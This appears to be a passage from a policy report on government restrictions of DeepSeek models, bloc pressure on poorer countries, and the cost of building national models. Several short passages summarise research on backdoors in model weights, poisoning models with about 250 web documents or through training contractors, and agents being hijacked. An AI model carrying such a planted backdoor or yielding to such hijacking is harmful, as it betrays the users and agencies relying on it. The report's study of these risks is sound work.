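- An agency's own copy of the weights is probably a DeepSeek product, even though the agency downloaded it for free and sends DeepSeek nothing.
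- DeepSeek-R1 rented through AWS is a third-party service that runs DeepSeek's model, so the phrase fits it well.
- Perplexity's R1 1776 is probably covered too, because Perplexity made it by training DeepSeek's weights further.
- A version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers is harder to place. It started from Meta's weights, but DeepSeek's model shaped it, and CrowdStrike found R1's bias against certain groups in a model of this kind.
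- A payroll program could be "developed using" DeepSeek if its programmers asked the model for help with the code. Nothing of the model remains in the finished program, so it would be strange to ban it, but the words could be read that way.

An agency would struggle to find the last two even if it wanted to remove them. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls third-party products a major tracking challenge. Vendors may know more about their products than agencies do, but a vendor that bought a component from another company may not know which base model is inside it.

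Because the order is vague, it will probably reach further in practice than DHS can enforce. A vendor with federal customers, whether foreign or domestic, has little to gain from arguing over a definition when it could switch to another model.

### How the stated risks fit the order

DHS gives several reasons for the order. Most of them concern DeepSeek's service.

| Risk cited by DHS | DeepSeek's own service | Self-hosted weights |
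|---|---|---|
| Servers are in China, where the state can gain access to company systems | Applies | Does not apply |
| Creating an account collects personal details and may track the user | Applies | Does not apply |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Does not apply unless other software, or an agent, sends the data out |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
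| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies |

The first four risks justify banning the app, the website and the programming interface, and would also justify banning a third-party product that secretly forwards text to DeepSeek. They don't justify removing weights from an agency's own server or cancelling a service that runs those weights in an American data centre. Only the risk in the last row could justify that part of the order.

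The order says that the "models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Bot Mutiny reports that the order then cites security research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, including NowSecure's analysis. The flaws NowSecure found in the app are not evidence about whether the model's weights are secure.

The word "malware" is also confusing, because malware in a download is a different problem from a backdoor in a model's weights. The order cites no evidence of a backdoor.

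DHS could have made a better case for "other security vulnerabilities" by citing CAISI's earlier finding that agents running on DeepSeek models were much easier to hijack than agents running on leading American ones. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the footnotes cite neither of the government's two evaluations of DeepSeek. The hijacking result is from September 2025 and covers older models, so it would not have settled the matter, but it does concern the weights themselves. It would better support keeping those models out of agents that read outside mail than deleting them from an isolated machine.

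The council may have seen better evidence than has been made public. The order says it was issued after a review of the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", and the law allows the council to use non-public information. A foreign government without access to that information can judge only the published reasons, so it would be unwise to treat the American order as independent proof that the weights are dangerous.

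Johnson notes that some of the privacy risks could apply to American models too, since every major AI service takes in users' prompts. Server location still matters to an American agency, because Chinese law does not reach a service that an American company runs in Virginia. A foreign ministry that applied DHS's reasoning consistently would have to ask which country's laws reach the American service.

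### China's reply

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to making trade and technology political, and said that China would protect the rights of its companies, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a TechCrunch report. Neither the notice nor that report included a statement from DeepSeek.

The complaint about overstretching is partly fair for self-hosted weights, which the order covers with hardly any evidence about them. It is much less persuasive for the app, because Mao's quoted words do not address the main risk DHS describes, that Chinese agencies could demand the data on DeepSeek's servers. China's own rules also keep unapproved foreign AI services from its public, so it accepts in principle that a government can restrict a foreign model for security reasons.

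The order does not rely on the complaint that DeepSeek copied American models. American security agencies published a joint advisory on that subject on 8 September, more than six weeks after the date on the order. If the US government settled that dispute with DeepSeek, the risks DHS lists would not change.

### Purchasing rules that exclude every foreign model

A separate American proposal would have covered AI from any foreign country, not just China. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the federal government's buying, drafted a contract clause on AI. According to an analysis on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, contractors could have used only "American AI Systems", with no AI components made, developed or controlled by non-US entities. The clause would also have overridden a vendor's ordinary commercial terms and required contractors to report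 incidents within 72 hours.

Read literally, the draft would exclude models from Mistral in France or a British university as well as Chinese ones. China's intelligence law and DeepSeek's careless handling of data couldn't justify excluding the French and British models. The draft makes more sense as industrial policy, or as protection against any foreign supplier cutting off access, a fear other governments have about the United States.

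GSA asked for comments on its draft by 20 March and issued a policy for new contracts on 1 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the policy incorporates some of the public comments and that agencies can use it immediately, before formal rule-making. A vendor should therefore check the October wording before assuming that the draft's ban on foreign components applies.

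### The House committees' proposals

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party want to extend restrictions well beyond DeepSeek. Their joint report of 20 November 2026 followed a seven-month investigation that included company documents, classified briefings and closed meetings with agencies and researchers. It makes five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
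2. They choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-leading performance, and no American open-weight model competes on the same terms.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models, and American companies help to supply training data.
4. Beijing promotes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and its companies have begun to charge for them.
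5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

For the fourth finding, the committees cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is better evidence of a strategy than low prices alone, since a private company might also sell cheaply to win customers. But winning dependent customers would not require sabotaging the product, and a hidden backdoor would put the strategy at risk.

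The fifth finding is the most relevant to whether the ministry can trust a downloaded model. Its general point is sound, because a benchmark almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, and CrowdStrike found worse code only because it added particular political words to its prompts. But ordinary tests can miss the same problems in American models, so the difficulty of testing doesn't by itself show that Chinese models are worse. The finding is a reason to test models in more varied ways.

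The committees make 12 recommendations. Smalley reports that they include building an American open-weight model, setting a standard for where models come from, and evaluating Chinese models systematically. Two others would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These are proposals to Congress and the government, and the report has no legal force.

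The infrastructure proposal would reach private companies. A power company with no federal contracts can use a DeepSeek model today, but the proposal could stop the company from using one to control the grid. The company might still be able to use the model to answer customers' emails, depending on which functions lawmakers defined as sensitive.

### Making companies disclose the models they use

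The committees also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI product. For the ministry's letter sorter, a useful list would name the base model and its version, everyone who had trained or compressed it since, and the company whose servers run it. The ministry would then know which tests to run if the model was Chinese, or that an American order could switch the product off if it was Claude.

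Disclosure is especially useful when a product passes through several companies. Suppose a developer adapts DeepSeek's weights, a second company puts the result in a text-analysis tool, and a third puts the tool in the letter sorter. If each company has a 90% chance of correctly passing on the model's origin, the ministry will learn it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With six companies the figure falls to 53%. (The 90% is invented, and companies that are required to report may do much better or simply copy what their supplier told them.)

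A list of a model's components is only reliable if the vendor fills it in truthfully. The rules also need to define which earlier models vendors must disclose. A vendor could honestly list a model built on Llama and trained on DeepSeek's answers as American if it only had to report the original weights. A good form would cover both the original weights and any models whose answers were used in training, whatever their country. A list of only Chinese components would be of little use to a buyer who also worries about losing access to American models.

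Disclosure is easier to justify than a ban because it does not assume that a foreign model is unsafe. It would also make a ban more practical. DHS has told agencies to remove products built with DeepSeek implementations, which they can do only if they know which products those are.

### Whether a wider ban is justified

The committees cite Chinese telecoms equipment as a reason to act early. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees also cite DJI, the Chinese drone maker, whose products had spread to police forces, farms and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

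An AI model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower, and the committees say that replacing models derived from it can take months. A developer may be able to swap one model for another in an afternoon, but the new model will respond differently to the same instructions, so the customer has to test everything again. If the government waits for proof of a backdoor, thousands of products may already depend on the model by the time it finds any.

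Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money up front. If he is right, advice to be careful will have little effect on a utility that can halve its costs with a cheaper model, and only a binding rule would change its behaviour.

A broad ban is also simpler to apply. If isolated machines are exempt, someone has to check that each one is isolated and stays that way after every software update. Agencies differ greatly in technical skill, and a complete ban on DeepSeek requires less judgement than a rule that depends on network settings. An agency with good American alternatives may lose little by following the ban.

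The comparison with Huawei overstates the cost of waiting. Phone companies had to buy new equipment and send people up masts to install it. An agency can replace an AI model without changing its hardware if it keeps its own data and avoids building its software around one model. Retesting each product for months would be expensive across a whole government, but the committees give no reason to expect every replacement to take as long as replacing a phone network.

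Derivatives are hard to trace, which also weakens the case for banning them. A ban would catch vendors who disclose a Chinese base model, while those who hide it or don't know about it could keep selling the same model under another name. An agency might then believe it had removed the risk and relax the limits on what its AI agents can do, even though those limits would protect it from both concealed Chinese models and faulty American ones.

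A wider ban could increase the risk of data leaving an agency. Suppose an agency replaces a self-hosted DeepSeek model with a closed American model on an outside company's servers. It no longer has to worry about DeepSeek's weights, but it now sends every letter to another organisation. If the agency is American, that company is at least subject to American law. A ministry elsewhere that made the same change would give a foreign company, and perhaps a foreign government, access to letters that had stayed on its own machines.

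On the published evidence, governments have good reason to ban DeepSeek's hosted service, and any product that sends text to it, from official work. They also have reason to keep poorly tested models of any origin out of powerful agents and critical systems. The evidence for removing every self-hosted copy is much weaker. A government could still remove them as a precaution, especially if it can afford alternatives, but it should give precaution as its reason instead of citing servers in China.

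The American order names only one Chinese AI developer, DeepSeek, so it is hard to defend even as a general precaution against Chinese model weights. An agency could delete a DeepSeek model from its own server and install Moonshot's Kimi instead without breaking the order, as long as Kimi did not count as a product developed using DeepSeek implementations.

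## How security concerns push poorer countries toward one supplier bloc

The American order against DeepSeek binds only American agencies and their contractors, so a ministry in Nairobi or Lima has no legal duty to follow it. The United States can still discourage that ministry from choosing a Chinese model by withholding something else its government wants.

A supplier bloc is the United States or China, together with the firms and allied states that supply chips, cloud services and models on its terms. Security concerns can push a country toward one bloc when its own officials fear that a model will leak data or contain a backdoor, or when another power has that fear and penalises the country for choosing the model. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these cases apart, because a minister who gives in to pressure will usually prefer to call the choice a security decision.

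### A simple cost model

Suppose a government is choosing one model for all its ministries, and adds up what each option costs in a year:

total cost = price + expected security loss + outside penalty

The expected security loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a leak that would cost $100 million is an expected loss of $1 million a year. The outside penalty is whatever another power takes away because of a country's choice of supplier, such as chips, investment or military cooperation.

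The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars a year. The government expects the same security loss from both models.

| Situation | Chinese model | American model | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 | Chinese |
| Washington imposes a penalty of 5 | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 | American |
| The same penalty is only 50% likely | 2 + 1 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 | Chinese |
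| Washington imposes 5 and Beijing imposes 2 | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 | Chinese |

In the second row, the government switches to the American model even though it considers both models equally risky. Any penalty above 4 would have the same effect. Without a penalty, the government would switch only if it expected to lose more than 5 a year from the Chinese model's security problems, five times its actual estimate.

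A long list of governments that avoid DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because some may have examined the model and found problems with it, while others may have considered only their relations with Washington.

Self-hosting doesn't help much. It can reduce the expected security loss, but even if it cut that loss to zero at no extra cost, the Chinese model in the second row would only tie with the American one at 7. The penalty depends on Washington's objections, which may extend to a copy that sends no data anywhere.

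The model simplifies by treating the government as a single buyer. A ministry that summarises letters pays the price from its own budget, but the penalty may fall on a data-centre company that can no longer get chips. The ministry would see a cost of 3 when the cost to the country would be 8.

### How the penalty reaches a country

American purchasing rules can affect companies in other countries. Federal contractors and subcontractors must keep excluded products out of federal work, check the government's list of orders at least every three months, and report any use they find within three business days, according to Morgan Lewis. A software firm in Nairobi that handles part of an American federal contract would probably have the same duties. It could still use DeepSeek for its Kenyan customers, but keeping two sets of tools apart costs money, and a small firm may drop DeepSeek altogether.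 A Kenyan ministry that buys from the firm would then get an American model, even if the Kenyan government had never decided against using DeepSeek.

Private customers can have a similar effect. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the administration could get American companies to drop Chinese models without an outright ban, and quotes a source who calls the actual process "slower and more durable". A company that drops them at home might plausibly ask its suppliers abroad to do the same, but there seems to be no documented case of a multinational forcing a supplier in a poorer country to give up a Chinese model.

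Chips give Washington much more leverage, because American companies design most of the best ones and the US government decides who may import them. Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026). The delay was apparently not a punishment for buying Chinese technology, but a government that has waited for one licence will consider whether such purchases could affect the next.

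Washington has also tried to discourage other countries from using Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors could violate American export controls because, it said, Huawei had relied on American technology to design and make them. *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reports that Washington later softened this to a general alert about the risks and removed a reference to use "anywhere in the world". China's commerce ministry responded by threatening legal consequences for any organisation or person who helped carry out the American measures. A company in a third country could therefore face a penalty from either side, as in the last row of the table.

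Investment is a milder form of pressure. Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals, gives members access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A country that loses its membership could lose that access. Aid agencies and development banks could go further and refuse to fund any project that runs on a Chinese model. None appears to have published such a rule, so this kind of pressure remains hypothetical for AI.

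The United States has threatened to stop sharing intelligence with countries that use Huawei equipment, as described below. It doesn't seem to have publicly made the same threat over DeepSeek. Such a threat would mean little to a government that receives hardly any American intelligence.

Some diplomatic pressure is unrelated to whether a model is safe to use. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise concerns with foreign governments about Chinese companies distilling American models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). After such a meeting, a government might avoid DeepSeek to stay on good terms with Washington, even if it learned nothing new about the safety of its own data.

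### The campaign against Huawei

The American campaign against Huawei's 5G phone networks is the closest precedent. American officials feared that Beijing could use the company to spy on its customers or to control important infrastructure. Huawei has consistently denied this and says it could withstand pressure from the Chinese government.

In May 2019 President Trump signed an order that effectively kept Huawei out of American 5G networks, and American officials then toured the world asking other governments to exclude it too. Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) recount in *The US Way or Huawei* that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned of consequences for intelligence sharing and for diplomatic and military ties. In August 2020 the United States added the Clean Network programme to counter threats to data and security from China and other authoritarian states.

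The United States stopped companies from selling essential chips to Huawei without a licence, and Huawei reportedly began to run out. This makes it harder to separate a government's own concerns about Huawei from the effects of American pressure. Even a government that had no fear of Chinese spying could now reasonably worry that the restrictions would leave Huawei unable to deliver.

Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Huawei Is Winning the 5G Race*, an analysis of every country's official policy, counts eight outright bans on Huawei besides the American one, nearly all by close American allies. Other governments kept Huawei out quietly. France declined to renew licences for its equipment, and Canada delayed its decision for so long that phone companies chose other suppliers, in case they had to replace Huawei's equipment later. The Canadian case is a useful warning about AI because the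 possibility of a ban was enough to make companies avoid a supplier.

Vietnam's phone companies also avoided Huawei without a formal ban. Eurasia Review's *Time To Revisit US Global Call To Ban Huawei* suggests that Vietnam may have been more worried about China than about pleasing Washington. Indonesia and Singapore heard the same American warnings but remained open to Huawei.

Christie and colleagues tried to separate such motives statistically. They scored the attitudes of 70 governments as of 15 October 2021, from 1 for full acceptance of Huawei to 4 for full rejection. They then tested three explanations:

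- A country that feels threatened by China might reject Huawei for its own safety, or might accept it to avoid angering Beijing.
- A country that relies on American protection might reject Huawei because Washington expects it to. Signs of such protection include formal treaties, American troops in the country and American arms sales.
- A country might side with whichever power it trades with more.

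States that relied on American security guarantees were far more likely to reject Huawei, while weaker states tended to accept it. Trade with China may have had a small effect on these decisions, and trade with the United States had none.

This supports the idea that an outside penalty can decide the matter, but doesn't prove it. A country that hosts American troops may do so because it already fears China, as Japan does, and it might have rejected Huawei without being asked. The sample also represents poorer countries badly, because it includes only the top third of the world's economies by size and leaves out many of the governments with the least money to spare.

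Bilal (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a qualitative study. Most American allies distanced themselves from Chinese telecoms companies, but many developing states in Africa and South Asia kept working with them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American pressure was reaching its limits because countries without a close security partnership with the United States had little to lose from its threats, and no American company could sell them a complete 5G network instead.

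Replacing equipment also costs money that many governments don't have. Huawei had built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks, so an African government that copied America's $5 billion removal programme would have had to replace much of its phone system.

The cost model can account for switching by adding a yearly cost to the option the country doesn't yet use. If moving to the American model costs 1.5 a year, its total rises from 7 to 8.5, and a country that already uses the Chinese model keeps it despite the penalty of 5. In *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, Nandi and Balasubramani (2025) expect switching costs to grow as companies build more of their work around DeepSeek.

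AI differs from 5G in ways that make the outcome hard to predict. The United States now has its own models and chips to sell, so it can offer a replacement and threaten to withhold it. But if a ministry summarises its letters with DeepSeek on its own server, American officials may never find out, which makes a penalty easier to risk.

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is the clearest case of access to chips determining the choice of supplier bloc. Its chairman is the country's national security adviser, so its choices are close to government policy. It had extensive links with Chinese companies, including a stake in ByteDance.

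Fortune (2023), citing the New York Times, reports that American security officials had warned G42 about its links to China. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that the company would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times. According to Al-Monitor (2023), he said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips.

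G42's reward came in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company after consulting both governments. Around the same time, Bloomberg reported that G42 was selling its stakes in Chinese companies in exchange for assured access to American technology. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that White House adviser Tarun Chhabra later called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

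The security concern was Washington's, and G42 paid to address it. Xiao's explanation doesn't suggest that G42 itself had found a fault in Chinese equipment. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, Emirati officials accept the American security argument for controlling chip exports, so they may not have seen the demand as unreasonable. But they were frustrated with how the United States applied those controls to their country.

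The Emirates had responded differently to American pressure over phone networks. The Council on Foreign Relations lists them among the close American partners that used Huawei for 5G anyway. One likely reason for the difference is that Washington had no 5G network to withhold, whereas G42 couldn't easily replace Nvidia's chips.

But Emirati officials told CSIS that they were separating from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties with both powers. CSIS also found that China was exerting considerable pressure of its own.

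The United Arab Emirates is rich, and the deal concerned hardware and investment stakes, not a choice between two language models. G42 could afford to drop its Chinese suppliers and was important enough for the US government to reward. A poorer country might face the same demand to drop Chinese suppliers without being offered $1.5 billion.

### Malaysia's withdrawn announcement

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched AI infrastructure that runs DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips, calling it "a national declaration". She said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025).

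The system she was launching was much smaller. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* describes it as a cloud service run by the Malaysian company Skyvast, with eight Ascend chips, about enough for one server.

Teo made the security case for self-hosting in almost the same terms as India's government. w.media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* reports that she argued running models like DeepSeek on servers in Malaysia would strengthen the country's independence in AI, because Malaysians would store and manage the data there.

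David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, shared reports of the speech on 20 May, and Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei about a day after she made them. The trade ministry then said that the project was a private initiative and was not part of any agreement between governments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia remained "fiercely independent" between the two powers, according to Domino Theory.

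The timing suggests American pressure. Washington had issued its warning about Ascend chips only the week before, and nobody in the Malaysian government reported finding a security problem with DeepSeek or Huawei in the day after the launch. However, no threat against Malaysia is on the public record, and the deputy minister may have presented a private company's small project as national policy, which her colleagues then corrected. Both explanations could be true, since the government would have more reason to correct an exaggeration quickly if it annoyed a country that controls the supply of chips.

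Malaysia's retraction concerned Huawei's chips and the government's role in the project. The government didn't declare DeepSeek unsafe or forbid Malaysians to use it.

### Other official positions on DeepSeek

Few governments in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia appear to have said formally whether they consider DeepSeek safe. Malaysia did state a position, though its government withdrew most of it.

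*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District (the region around the capital), defends access to open models like DeepSeek's. *Appropriate Technology for the Digital Age* (2025), a paper on the website of Thailand's foreign ministry, considers whether DeepSeek might suit developing countries better than other AI technology, and describes tension between the United States and China as a growing obstacle. Neither paper is government policy.

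A government may have no rule against DeepSeek because it likes the model, because it hasn't looked into the matter, or because any statement would offend either Washington or Beijing, so the lack of a rule doesn't necessarily mean approval. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, treated it as approval when it wrote in March 2025 that only a few governments had restricted DeepSeek while most of the world had embraced it.

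### Countries that use both blocs

Outside pressure does not seem to reliably push countries into one bloc. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and in July it became one of 29 founding signatories of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, Beijing's rival group. As of October, it was the only country in both.

Kazakhstan's technology is just as mixed. RUSI reports that both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and that two of its main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, start from weights Meta published. A third model, AlemLLM, came out of a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, while Kazakh teachers use AI through licences from OpenAI, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times. A Kazakh ministry could run an American or Chinese model on American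 chips.

The United States has considered making countries choose between AI blocs. In August Reuters described a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country can't combine Pax Silica with groups whose expectations conflict with it. El-Taher (2026) argues in *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* that the choice could affect a country's access to advanced chips, investment and data centres. Indonesia and Pakistan, which are much poorer than the Emirates, also signed the Chinese agreement, so they would have to consider such a demand.

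As of 9 November, Washington had not sent the letter, and Kazakhstan was still working with both sides. In the cost model, the gap between the two AI models is 4 without any pressure, so a penalty of 5 changes the decision only if the government thinks it at least 80% likely (80% of 5 is 4). The government probably doesn't think the penalty is that likely while the letter is unsent, but it might if Washington sends it.

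The draft, as Reuters quotes it, is about joining rival organisations and contains no objection to running a Chinese model. A country could leave Beijing's group and keep DeepSeek on its servers, although Pax Silica's long-term aim is to reduce its members' reliance on adversaries for AI models.

Kazakhstan also has more to bargain with than most countries. It has large reserves of critical minerals that the United States wants to buy from a source other than China, so expelling it would hurt both sides. A country without minerals, a large market or a useful location would find it harder to refuse.

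African governments also split their purchases between American and Chinese suppliers, with less publicity. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* cites agriculture, where they have used American start-ups and technical innovation alongside Chinese infrastructure, training and applied research. Buying each layer from a different bloc is a sensible way to limit dependence, but it works only while neither supplier objects to the other. If an American chip supplier required its customers to remove Chinese models, the arrangement would end.

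### Price and language

Many poorer countries may choose AI models for reasons other than security. Quansah (2025), in *DeepSeek R1*, a Carnegie Endowment article on what the model means for Africa, concentrates on cost and adaptability. African developers can download the model, train it further in languages such as Swahili, Hausa or Amharic, and adapt it to local needs in health care or finance. Quansah says almost nothing about data leaks and does not mention backdoors. The main obstacles he identifies are a lack of computing power, reliable data centres, research funding and supportive policies.

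Jane Munga puts it more bluntly in a later Carnegie article, writing that for African developers, choosing a model is a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. Both accounts are analysts' judgements, and neither analyst measured how any government weighed price against security. But both are consistent with the Huawei record, since countries that needed affordable networks mostly kept buying Huawei's.

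The cost model helps explain why price can hide the effect of security fears. In the first row of the table, the Chinese model is cheaper by 4, so a government would still choose it even if it expected four times as much security damage as from the American one (4 a year instead of 1). An observer might conclude that the government didn't care about security, when it couldn't afford to act on its concern.

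Language support affects the cost of using a model, because staff have to correct the summaries of one that handles Amharic badly. It doesn't generally favour one bloc. Kazakhstan, for example, has built Kazakh-language models on American weights and also has one from a Chinese partnership. For language support, open weights matter more than the maker's nationality, because a government can train them further on its own texts.

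A lower American price would also reduce the threatened penalty needed to change the decision. If American companies cut their price from 6 to 3, the American total would fall to 4, and a penalty of just over 1 would be enough. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that without a tangible American offer, developing countries may pay little attention to complaints about their technological ties with China. The Council on Foreign Relations had recommended the same approach for 5G, saying the United States should help finance networks from Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung so that countries had an alternative.

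### Pressure that favours China

American security measures can also push countries toward the Chinese bloc. The Biden administration's rule on AI exports exempted 18 allies and limited access to advanced chips for more than 120 other countries, many of them in Africa. Quansah thought it plausible that African governments would turn to China in response. CSIS's *An Open Door* likewise warns that American export controls could hamper AI projects in developing countries and drive those countries toward Chinese partners. Sacks made a similar argument when he cited the Malaysian speech as a reason to repeal the Biden rule.

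*The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, some of the demand will move to suppliers outside Western rules and some to tools that nobody monitors. If a ministry loses permission to run DeepSeek on its own server and can't afford an American service, its staff may paste letters into DeepSeek's app instead, which would leave its data less safe than before the restriction.

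In the cost model, an American restriction of this kind raises the cost of the American option. If limited access to chips adds 2 a year, the American total rises to 9, and the Chinese model again has the lower total, at 8, even with the full penalty. Buyers who remember the sudden shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would also expect a larger security loss from the American option.

Restricting chip exports makes it harder for Washington to use chips as a reward for dropping Chinese suppliers. G42 gave up its own because it expected American chips in return. A country with little prospect of getting those chips has little to lose when Washington threatens to withhold them, and it can download DeepSeek's weights for free.

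## How security concerns push countries toward domestic models, and how domestic those are

A government that wants to depend on neither supplier bloc can pay for a model of its own. Officials tend to call these models national or "sovereign", but the label covers everything from a model trained from scratch inside the country to a copy of Meta's or Alibaba's weights further trained on some local text. How developers built the model determines which of the four fears the government has addressed.

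### Three routes to a national model

A developer that trains a model from scratch gathers the text, designs the model and sets every weight in its own training run, starting from random numbers. No foreign company has handled the weights, so a government doesn't have to worry that DeepSeek or OpenAI planted a backdoor in them.

Outsiders can still plant a backdoor in a domestic model. National developers collect text from the public web like other developers, and Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to poison models that were trained from scratch. Developers also pay contractors to write example answers for the later stages of training, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors.

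In continued training, a developer takes a foreign model with open weights and trains it further on billions of words of new text, using the model's original training process. This can teach the model a good deal about a region. But according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, the developer inherits the base model's cultural biases and its makers' design choices, such as how it splits words into tokens. A backdoor in the base model may fade during this training or survive it.

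Light adaptation means further training a foreign model on a much smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with good answers. This mainly changes the model's language and manner.

| Fear | Training from scratch | Continued training | Light adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the country | Depends on who runs the servers | Same | Same |
| Hidden backdoor | Removes the foreign developer's; poisoned web text is still a risk | May weaken one, unreliably | Probably leaves it in place |
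| Security flaws and political slant | Replaces them with the national developer's own | Changes some and may add others | Changes mainly what the examples cover |
| Loss of supply | The country can make a successor if it can get chips | The copy keeps working, but a newer base has to come from abroad | Same |

The first row is the same in every column because a ministry can run any of these models on its own machines, just as it can run DeepSeek's. A government whose only concern is that citizens' letters will leave the country doesn't need a national model.

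### What each route costs

The computing needed to train a model is roughly

operations = 6 × weights × tokens of training text.

The 6 is a rule of thumb. Each weight is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects the model.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the job takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost roughly $9 million. A cluster of 1,024 chips would take about six months.

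Meta's Llama 3.1 provides a check on the estimate, because one version has 70 billion weights and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Meta reports 39.3 million chip-hours for the whole family, which also includes models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. Dividing those hours in proportion to size gives about 5.7 million for the 70-billion-weight model, which would cost $11 million at the same price per hour. The estimate is therefore a little low but in the right range.

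The formula gives very different results for national projects:

| Model | Route | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 70-billion example | From scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 million | $8.75 million |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | From scratch | 106 billion, about 10 billion used per token | 12 trillion | 500,000 | $1 million |
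| Latam-GPT | Continued training | 70 billion | 300 billion | 87,500 | $175,000 |
| SEA-LION v4 (Singapore) | Continued training | 32 billion | 100 billion | 13,300 | $27,000 |
| N-ATLAS (Nigeria) | Light adaptation | 8 billion | 392 million | 13 | $26 |

Sarvam 105B is cheap for its size because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. These models usually run chips less efficiently, so the true figure is probably higher. The $26 for N-ATLAS covers a single pass through the training text. Ten passes would have cost about $260, or a few times that if the developers wasted most of the chips' time.

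Florez (2026), the project's head of pre-training, uses the same formula in his slides, *Latam GPT*, and puts the cost of continued training at $360,000, about twice the figure above. He also estimates that it would take six days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips. That looks optimistic, and four weeks is more realistic, because finishing in six days would require each chip to do nearly five times as much useful work as assumed here.

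Computing for the final run is only part of the budget. Suppose, to use invented figures, that experiments and failed runs in the 70-billion example use twice as much computing as the final run, and that 60 staff cost $80,000 a year each for two years. The total, including the final run, is then about $36 million. Many governments could pay that once, but they would have to pay it again for each new model, and a leading model costs far more.

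### How domestic the existing models are

Sarvam, the Indian start-up that also sells access to Chinese models, has the best-documented claim to a model trained from scratch. India selected it to build a national model under the $1.2 billion IndiaAI Mission, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Sarvam says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both models entirely in India on computing the Mission provided, and developed every stage of the process itself.

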